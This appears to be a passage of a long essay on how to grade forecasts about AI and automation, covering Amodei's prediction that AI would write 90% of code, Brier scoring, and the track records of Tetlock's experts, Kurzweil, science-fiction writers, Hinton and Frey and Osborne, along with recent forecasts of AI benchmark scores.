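Taylor graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and said the number of lines was not a relevant metric. A reader objected that lines are a natural way to measure the amount of code and were probably what Amodei had in mind. Taylor replied that a worldwide count is not interesting because anyone can write a script that generates endless lines. She preferred to count code "actually merged" at big technology companies, meaning code that engineers have accepted into the main version of a product. She expected that AI had written less than 90% of that code at the time.

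A later figure supports her. Google reported its own share as 75% in April 2026, seven months after the deadline. Google builds coding models and has strong reasons to use them, so the average for large firms in September 2025 was very probably lower.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt graded the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone. He considered this the charitable reading and still doubted that the forecast had come true. Amodei had by then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it held on many teams but not uniformly. If some teams are at 90% and the rest are below it, the company as a whole is also below 90%.

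Some readers disputed that this version is charitable. One commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that AI can write more of the code in simple projects than in complex ones like building AI, so Anthropic's share might be lower than other companies'. On the other hand, Anthropic's engineers have free access to its best models and a motive to use them. Company figures are better evidence than either argument. *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa* (Salvatico, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic would be unlikely to describe its share that way if it had already passed 90% the previous September.

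Some engineers at Anthropic reached that level earlier. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), but one enthusiast's share is a poor guide to the share across the company.

The first forecast was false on all three readings, so a grader does not have to decide which one Amodei meant. The second is harder to fault. AI was not writing essentially all of the code in March 2026, even at Anthropic, but he had said only that this "may" happen.

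### What a late arrival is worth

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, a year after the deadline. The figure comes from the IPO filing of Anthropic, which sells Claude. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" and that nobody outside the company has verified its internal figures.

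The filing also says that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, which makes the 90% harder to interpret. If people wrote 10% of that code, each engineer was writing at least four and a half times as much by hand as engineers contributed in total in 2024, even though they were supposedly spending their days directing Claude. So Claude's true share was probably closer to 98%, or else the count includes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

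Greenblatt had suspected the second problem a year earlier. Redwood Research quotes his guess that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code". METR (2026) raises similar doubts about Anthropic's figures and suggests that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. If it uses exactly twice as many, an AI that wrote 90% of the lines would account for about 82% of what the code does. What the code does matters more here than its length, because Amodei was answering a question about jobs.

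Even if the September figure is sound, the forecast still missed its deadline. The date was the most useful part of what he said, since plenty of people already believed that AI would write most code eventually. A firm that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because it trusted the six-month forecast would have been short of staff for at least a year. If forecasts that came true late counted as correct, no forecast of this kind could ever fail, because its defenders could always ask for more time.

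A forecast that comes true late is still evidence that the forecaster had the direction right. Someone who had expected AI coding tools to fade away was more wrong about September 2026 than Amodei was. The delay also suggests how to adjust his other forecasts. He allowed three to six months and his own company took about eighteen, so his dates for code were early by a factor of three or more. But one case doesn't justify tripling all his deadlines, and how quickly Anthropic's engineers adopt its software may be a poor guide to how quickly banks lay people off.

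A record should therefore have one column for whether the event happened by the deadline and another for when, if ever, it happened afterwards. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, in effect filled in the second column. In March 2025 he put the forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. Instead, he concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and that Amodei's remarks had been too facile. Gruber's verdict may be milder than Taylor's because he judged the situation in March 2026, while she graded the forecast against its September 2025 deadline.

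### Scoring a forecast that has no number

A verdict of true or false treats a forecast of 51% and a forecast of 99% alike. The Brier score tells them apart. It is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

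Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without the squaring, her expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better to claim certainty.

Amodei's warning about jobs used the word "could" and gave no probability. Two readers scoring it in 2030 would get different results if one took "could" to mean 30% and the other took it to mean 70%.

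| | "Could" read as 30% | "Could" read as 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| It does not | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If unemployment stays low, the first reader will score Amodei's forecast as better than a coin flip and the second will score it as much worse. They agree about what he said and what happened, so the difference comes entirely from how they read one word. The speaker can also exploit this ambiguity by saying in 2030 that "could" always meant 30%, though he may sincerely remember it that way.

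Averaging the two readings gives 50% and a score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who uses a sufficiently vague word gets the same score whether or not the event occurs. Another idea is to score the whole range from 30% to 70%. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, worked on a generalized Brier score for forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. But *Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, relies on a later theorem by the same three statisticians, which proves that no rule for scoring such ranges can ensure, as the Brier score does for single probabilities, that only an honest answer gets the best expected score. It is simpler to publish the score at both ends of the range.

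The code forecast is less open to interpretation, because "I think we'll be there" is stronger than "could". A reader who takes it as 80% would score it 0.64. In the same talk, Amodei gave "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" to a different forecast, that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within about two to four years. That figure is only a hint of how sure he is when he sounds sure.

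### Inferring probabilities from the text

Organizations that publish forecasts in words have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to score such forecasts without the writers' cooperation. The researchers tried it on 14 documents about countries such as Iran, Iraq and Sudan. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's and two from the American intelligence agencies.

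The researchers first extracted every event that a document predicted, keeping close to the original words even when these were vague. Several readers then wrote down the probability that the document conveyed for each event, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the answers. Other people judged whether each event had happened. They saw a plain statement in the past tense but not the document, so they didn't know whether its writers had expected the event or ruled it out. Finally, the researchers scored the inferred probabilities as they would any others.

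One document from 2007 predicted that outsiders were not likely to be "a major driver of violence" in Iraq. One reader took this to mean a probability of 80%, another took it to mean 85%, and a third declined to answer. One rater judged that the prediction had failed, and another could not tell. The researchers accepted the first rater's verdict, which gave the document an error of 0.83.

The 14 documents yielded 237 events, and the raters reached a usable verdict on 187 of them. The forecasts were poor when measured by the average gap between probability and outcome, which was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for answering 50% to everything. Their calibration was good, since events happened about as often as their inferred probabilities implied, with an average discrepancy of 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 happened.

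Lehner and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the writers left out obvious matters and wrote mostly about things they thought likely, so most of the inferred probabilities were between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only her 75% forecasts would have an average gap of 0.375, which is no better than the average for these documents. Calibration is the fairer test when writers pick their own subjects, as they do in most essays and interviews about AI.

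The method has weaknesses that matter for AI forecasts. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time, which implies that each was right about 88% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Raters also differed consistently, with one averaging 71% and another 62% on the same documents. The 50 events without a verdict were presumably among the vaguest, so the scores cover the writers' clearer predictions. The researchers also excluded forecasts that depended on other events, which would have ruled out the version of the jobs warning that Amodei gave in November 2025, because it begins "without intervention".

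Hindsight may also have inflated the scores, because most of the readers worked years after the events. To check, the researchers had three of the documents read at the start of the period they covered. Those forecasts scored slightly better than the rest, but they should have scored worse if hindsight had inflated the other scores. This is only mildly reassuring because there were just three documents. The one on Sudan did extremely well, and the one on Iran and Iraq did worse than a coin flip.

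A forecast can also score fairly well and still be of little use. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, a 2018 follow-up, compared intelligence reports with a prediction market and found that reading the reports did not, on average, make readers more accurate.

The jobs warning suits this method well if someone starts now. A dozen people who haven't followed the debate could read the original Axios column and write down the probabilities it conveys that unemployment will reach 10% by May 2030 and that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear. Recording their answers before the outcome is known would prevent anyone from reinterpreting "could" to fit it. In 2030, raters who haven't read the column will also have to judge whether the second claim came true.

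### Keeping a fair record

A single graded claim is weak evidence about a forecaster, and a badly chosen set of claims can give a false impression. Taylor graded eleven predictions about 2025 and found one correct and one partly correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, who predicted that no AI system would complete more than four tasks from a list of hard ones. If she had included more predictions that nothing dramatic would happen, the success rate would have been much higher.

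The collector should therefore decide which predictions to include before looking at any outcomes, using a rule that someone else could apply, such as taking every dated prediction from a person's interviews that year. One of Taylor's readers proposed a script to gather all the checkable predictions of about a hundred prominent commentators. Such a rule also includes unremarkable predictions, such as "Unemployment will stay between 3% and 7% through 2027." These get no headlines, but getting them right shows that a forecaster can predict ordinary years, which her boldest remarks can't show.

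Open claims need to stay on the list too. Suppose someone makes ten independent predictions that something will happen by 2030, each with a 40% chance, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the period. Halfway through, about two will have come true and none will have failed, so a tally of settled claims will show a perfect record. By the end, about four of the ten will have come true. Predictions that something will not happen have the opposite problem, since a bet like Guive Assadi's against high unemployment can lose in any year but can win only at the end.

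Independent graders are better than forecasters grading themselves, especially if the graders don't know who made the prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with roughly ten predictions, which its writers grade a year later. They never edit the wording, and they publish a reason for each verdict so that others can object, which is more than most forecasters do. When graders disagree, the record should show each verdict, because readers learn more from that than from an average. For example, a chatbot gave the code forecast an F, Taylor called it "false in the relevant sense" and Gruber said it "wasn't exactly right".

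Partial credit can change a forecaster's record more than any single verdict. For its 2025 predictions, the State of AI Report counted two hits, five partials and three misses, which is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if a partial counts as half. The report gives a partial to a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example by approaching a threshold without crossing it. Graders may disagree about how close is close enough. If AI wrote 70% of Anthropic's code in September 2025, one grader might give Amodei half a point and another nothing. The grading rule should set a minimum beforehand, such as four-fifths of the way to the cut-off, and should state whether a prediction that comes true late counts. The State of AI Report does not count late ones. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and it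 still counts that as a miss although the prediction later came true.

A success rate means little without a baseline. Across all years, the report's writers have graded 69 predictions and count 33 as full hits. They argue, correctly, that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of their predictions were of unusual events. But without probabilities, nobody can say how much better than chance 33 hits is.

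Forecasts stated as probabilities are easy to compare. Suppose a forecaster gives ten striking events a 60% chance each, and three of them happen. Her average Brier score is 0.30. A rival who knows nothing about AI looks up how often such events happened in the past, gives each a 20% chance, and gets a better score of 0.22. The forecaster did pick events that were more likely than usual, since three out of ten is above 20%, but she scored worse because her 60% was further from the actual 30% than the rival's 20% was. For the jobs warning, the rival would be someone who ignores AI and puts the chance of 10% unemployment at about 8%.

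## What earlier records of vague predictions show

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent almost 20 years testing whether specialists forecast better than someone who only looks up how often things happened in the past. Starting in the 1980s, he asked people who commented or advised on politics and the economy for a living to forecast events such as elections and recessions. His book about the study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper he co-wrote. The figure in some accounts is 82,361, probably because each question had three possible answers and the probability of each was counted separately.

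Pundits rarely volunteer a probability, so Tetlock wrote the questions himself, each with three answers that covered every possibility without overlapping. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the answers according to how likely she thought each was. If she foresaw serious trouble for an economy, she had to decide how many points to give the lowest band, and she couldn't answer only the questions that suited her.

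The experts predicted less accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue, and than more complex statistical models. They still knew something, because other people did even worse, as Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

Overconfidence accounted for much of the experts' poor scores. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not happen. As with the forecaster who gave ten striking events a 60% chance each, overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. An expert who picked the right answer more often than chance could still score worse than someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three possible answers a one-third chance.

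When their forecasts failed, many experts told Tetlock that they had only been wrong about the timing, that the event had almost happened, or that an outside shock had interfered. He rescored the forecasts to give credit for some of these excuses, which narrowed the gap between better and worse forecasters but did not close it.

The software engineer and blogger Dan Luu quotes a later book in which Tetlock says that his experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they forecast five years ahead. This gives some reason to doubt a warning with a five-year deadline, like Amodei's, although few of Tetlock's questions were about technology.

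### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Futurists choose their own subjects, and someone else has to later turn their prose into statements that can be graded. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, published long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. In an earlier count, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had counted 108 predictions and graded 89 as entirely correct.

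Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, divided the same predictions into 172 statements. He asked nine volunteers to mark them, in random order, as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them separately and much more harshly (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. The table counts "weakly true" as right and "weakly false" as wrong.

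| Grader | Predictions | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list, various years | 7% | Not used | 93% |

The first three rows cover the same predictions from one book, so the difference between 86% and 30% comes entirely from how people divided and graded them.

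Kurzweil read his own wording generously. He had predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eyes as correct because a few such displays existed. He gave himself credit for predictions that were a few years early too, because the book made predictions by decade. Armstrong told his nine volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011, so this leniency about dates explains less of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and theirs than it seems to.

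The success rate also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. A grader who treats the two halves as one prediction would record a miss. Splitting them would give a 50% success rate, although the correct half predicted only that local roads would stay mostly the same. Armstrong tried out his method on ten predictions and found half of them at least partly true, but a reader who required every part to be right put the figure at 10% to 20%.

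The results for 2019 are worse, as one would expect from predictions made twice as far ahead. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of verdicts were "true" and 52% "false". Luu objects to adding up verdicts because volunteers skipped some statements. He prefers to average the verdicts on each statement first, which leaves only 3 of the 105 statements clearly true. His objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions, where the nine volunteers returned about a third of the possible verdicts, than for the 2019 ones, where the 34 volunteers returned 86%. Averaging also reduces the share that is clearly false from 52% to about 30%, because it moves every statement on which people disagree towards the middle. By either method, far more of the predictions failed than succeeded.

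The volunteers were unanimous about only five statements, which were all false and concerned lifelike virtual reality or long-distance touch. The statement they rated truest was that the "human underclass" would continue to be an issue. This prediction was less obvious in 1999 than it sounds now, because many people then expected technology to bring general abundance, but making it required no insight into computers.

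### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Arb, a research consultancy, graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, using only their nonfiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, says he chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction and not for being right. (This is less true of Clarke, whom many people credit with foreseeing communications satellites.)

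Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein, and pulled out every prediction it could find. It graded each one as right, wrong, or in a third group for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Leaving out the third group, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Most of these predictions were about events at least 30 years ahead. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either". Graders can also wrongly mark a forecaster down, and Leech admits he often smirked at a claim before realising it had come true under a different name.

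Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the first kind, and subtracting one from the other gives the second:

| | Right about what technology could do | Right about technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
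| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse on effects than on abilities. Together they were right about 51% of the abilities and 35% of the effects. Grading may explain part of the gap, since one working device is enough to confirm an ability, whereas an effect has to spread before people accept that it has happened. One of Clarke's successes can be read as either kind of prediction. In 1964 he wrote that in perhaps fifty years a man would be able to conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky counts this as correct, assuming it refers to making a business call. It would be much more doubtful as a claim about where people could work without any loss of productivity.

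*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is a more professional example. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list in 2002, and according to Karnofsky it judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. For computers and communications the figure was about 80%, which Albright attributed to steady trends in the underlying components. Kahn and Wiener had some foresight but were far too confident if "very likely" meant 90%. The whole list would then have a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time.

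Karnofsky considers results like these respectable, because many of the predictions were far from obvious and half-right guesses about the distant future are still worth having. Luu judges futurists much more harshly. He took his sample from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing them himself, and graded each prediction strictly as written. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu did not score several others, including Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, because most of their predictions were too vague.

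Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because Luu counts near misses as misses, whereas Karnofsky leaves them out. Counting all of Arb's ambiguous cases as misses would lower Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, still far above the scores of Luu's futurists. The rest of the difference comes from whose predictions were graded and how strictly the graders read them. Luu says that Arb gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov only asks questions about computers in sport, and to a claim that something "may well" happen. Luu would have graded neither, because neither could turn out false.

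Luu's grading of Steve Yegge, a programmer he admires, gives some idea of how much strict grading lowers a score. Graded as written, four and a half of Yegge's nine predictions were right, or 50%. With credit for being directionally right, Luu would give him seven or eight, or 78% to 89%. Because one grader judged the same short list both ways, the more lenient rule alone accounts for the increase of about 30 or 40 points.

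Easy predictions can raise a score just as much. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That record shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but little ability to foresee a big change. Someone who got all 20 safe predictions right but only 2 out of 20 bold ones could truthfully advertise a success rate of 55%.

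### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in the autumn of 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said "People should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. His forecast was about what deep learning would be able to do, but his advice also assumed an effect on jobs, which he did not forecast separately.

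Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten years in the autumn of 2026. Employers still want radiologists. American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025. That May, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily in radiology, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. If hospitals had followed his advice to stop training radiologists, they would now be missing about five years' worth of new specialists, since training takes at least five years after medical school.

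AI did improve at reading scans, and by 2017 researchers were claiming that their software matched radiologists at narrow tasks such as spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and carry out procedures. One study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. Software that worked at one hospital often did worse at another, and a doctor usually still had to sign the report. Hospitals also ordered more scans.

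Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The first two points are fair. The third is true of AI's ability to read scans, which improved as he expected. But the number of radiologists, which was what mattered to anyone choosing a career, rose instead of falling.

Hinton's mistake also complicates Luu's finding that deep knowledge of a subject makes for better predictions. Few people knew more than Hinton about image recognition, but the effect he predicted depended just as much on how hospitals work.

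### How "47% of jobs" became a forecast

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerization. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using nine measures of what a job requires, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%, and 47% of workers were in those occupations.

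Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They had forecast what machines would be able to do, with a very loose deadline. Journalists and politicians commonly retold this as a forecast that machines would take nearly half of all jobs within 20 years. The paper's title, *The Future of Employment*, made that reading easy.

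As a forecast of job losses, "The Future of Employment" has done badly so far. US payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in late 2013 to roughly 158 million in 2025. The paper gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of being automatable and heavy-truck drivers 79%, yet the number of people in both occupations grew by about a fifth or more over the next decade. The number of telemarketers, rated at 99%, fell by more than half, although foreign call centers and people's reluctance to answer unknown numbers may explain much of that. The popular reading of the paper, that the jobs would be lost within two decades, can't be fully checked until 2033.

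The 47% is almost impossible to grade as an estimate of what computers could do, because nobody has tested them on each of the 702 jobs. The figure also depends heavily on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, since an accountant who spends half her day with clients, for example, is less automatable than her job title suggests. They put the American share at 9%.

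Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs is also partly outdated because it treated creative and social intelligence, along with work in cluttered physical spaces, as the main obstacles to automation. Generative AI can now write, draw and converse, and Frey and Osborne have since published a reappraisal that takes this into account. The original ranking could have misled a reader who retrained from bookkeeping to commercial illustration in 2013, even though the total number of jobs rose.

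### Which lessons the records support

Vague wording makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, at least when they or their admirers do the grading. This is the best-supported lesson from earlier records, and Kurzweil's predictions provide the clearest evidence because different people graded the same text. Strict graders mark vague predictions wrong or leave them out, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows the grader's rules.

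There is also fair evidence that forecasters get the timing wrong more often than the direction. Translating telephones, live captions and good speech recognition all arrived, but later than Kurzweil expected. This pattern is partly a result of the type of prediction being graded. As Armstrong noted, most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they become true, so a late grader will always find more hits than an early one. The same applies to a forecast that AI will at some point do a given task. It also applies to a forecast that unemployment will reach 10%, if a single month is enough, because unemployment will probably reach 10% eventually, whatever the cause.

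Some forecasts get the direction wrong too. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A later edition changed this to the 1970s and 1980s. Famine on that scale never came, and Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented it, because he had said that crash programs would not. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, Luu notes, he was giving 2029 as the date. The deadline had moved back 18 years in 15 years, so the prediction was not simply late.

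People also assume that a technology will be widely used once it works well enough, as the cases of the radiologists and the 47% show. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place at a distance. Video calling had been good enough for years by then, but both predictions came true only in 2020, when a pandemic closed offices and schools. Dixon made a related mistake when he predicted that phone lines would become very cheap and concluded that homes would have many of them. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead.

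These records are much weaker evidence for some other conclusions people draw from them. The success rates can't serve as probabilities for new claims. Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein were right about 35% of effects, but that figure mixes bold claims with safe ones, so it doesn't mean Amodei's warning has a 35% chance of coming true. The records also don't show that doubters are reliable. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly saw that AI researchers were underestimating problems such as ambiguity in language. But he also suggested that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, and they have since become better than every human at chess and learned to translate most texts.

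### Does a slow past bind a faster technology?

People who expect large effects by 2030 can reply that these records concern slower or weaker technologies. Tetlock's simple rules did well because most years resemble the year before, but such rules fail at the turning points people most want to foresee. Earlier inventions needed new wires, roads or factories, while a chatbot reaches people through phones and computers they already own, and its makers can improve it for everyone overnight.

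Kurzweil gave much the same reply in 1999. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that progress in information technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. His predictions for 2019 already assumed much faster change than in the past, and most of them still failed. His record shows that someone can be right that a technology is accelerating and still badly overestimate how much daily life will change by a given date. The reply could be right this time, because AI software may be progressing faster in 2026 than hardware and medicine were in 2019.

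Faster AI progress wouldn't change the lesson about vague wording, because people could still read "common" or "could" generously. But the lesson about adoption might no longer hold, because some of the delays could shrink. In radiology, hospitals had to fit software into old systems, doctors remained legally responsible for the diagnosis, and patients still needed someone to explain it. Programmers face few of these obstacles. They need no license and can often test code within seconds, which helps explain why AI spread through their work so quickly. But Amodei's warning covers half of all entry-level office jobs. For it to come true, the delays would also have to shrink for trainee auditors, whose firms must answer for the accounts they sign, and for junior lawyers, whose employers are liable for bad advice.

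## How recent forecasts about AI's effects have fared

Forecasts made since 2022 test more directly whether AI is different, because they concern the chatbots, coding tools and companies that exist now. Graders have published results for five sets: a public survey, a forecasting tournament, the State of AI Report, Jessica Taylor's list and the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of the questions that have come due are about AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) or what companies and researchers would do. Few are about effects on society, so an overall success rate is poor evidence of whether a warning like Amodei's is right.

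### Forecasts of test scores

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which the same people forecast both AI's test scores and its effects for the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, analyzed answers from 421 forecasters. Almost three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The forecasters were surely more inclined than most people to expect large effects.

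The table shows their median forecasts. Some respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
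| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two of the five medians were almost exact, and the largest error was 20 points, on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because they would suggest that the companies' models could carry out cyberattacks. The ranges were also about the right width, since on average 81% of them contained the outcome. The average was only 65% for revenue and public concern, which suggests that people were overconfident about effects. The evidence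 for this is weak because there were only two such questions, and all the ranges for a question depend on the same outcome.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the others did, but their forecasts were no more accurate. A year of test results therefore gave little reason to trust one group's view of the future over the other's.

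Forecasters in an earlier exercise did much worse at predicting AI's test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, the experts had given these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result, a gold-medal performance in July 2025.

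Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters presumably did better than the experts on subjects other than AI. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for the AI benchmarks.

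The predictions for 2025 that Taylor (jessicata) graded mostly erred in the other direction, with eight of the eleven too high. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The only clear underestimate was Taylor's own 2023 prediction that AI would probably still fail some word puzzles that people find easy. She attributes her mistake mainly to not foreseeing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

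The tournament and the list differ so much partly because of who made the forecasts. Tournament participants answered set questions. Taylor collected claims that people had chosen to publish, and she warns that such people tend to expect impressive AI soon.

Some newer forecasts have again been too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions from that January, reports that the prediction of how long a software task AI could complete looked too conservative by early March. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top math journal also seemed to have failed by the summer, although the evidence turned out to be more ambiguous.

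The earliest check on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, also concerns a test. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about five years earlier than predicted. But a reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, about three more than the 2026 forecast implied.

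### Revenue and investment

The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The true figure was almost twice that, so their forecast was too low even though they expected a lot from AI.

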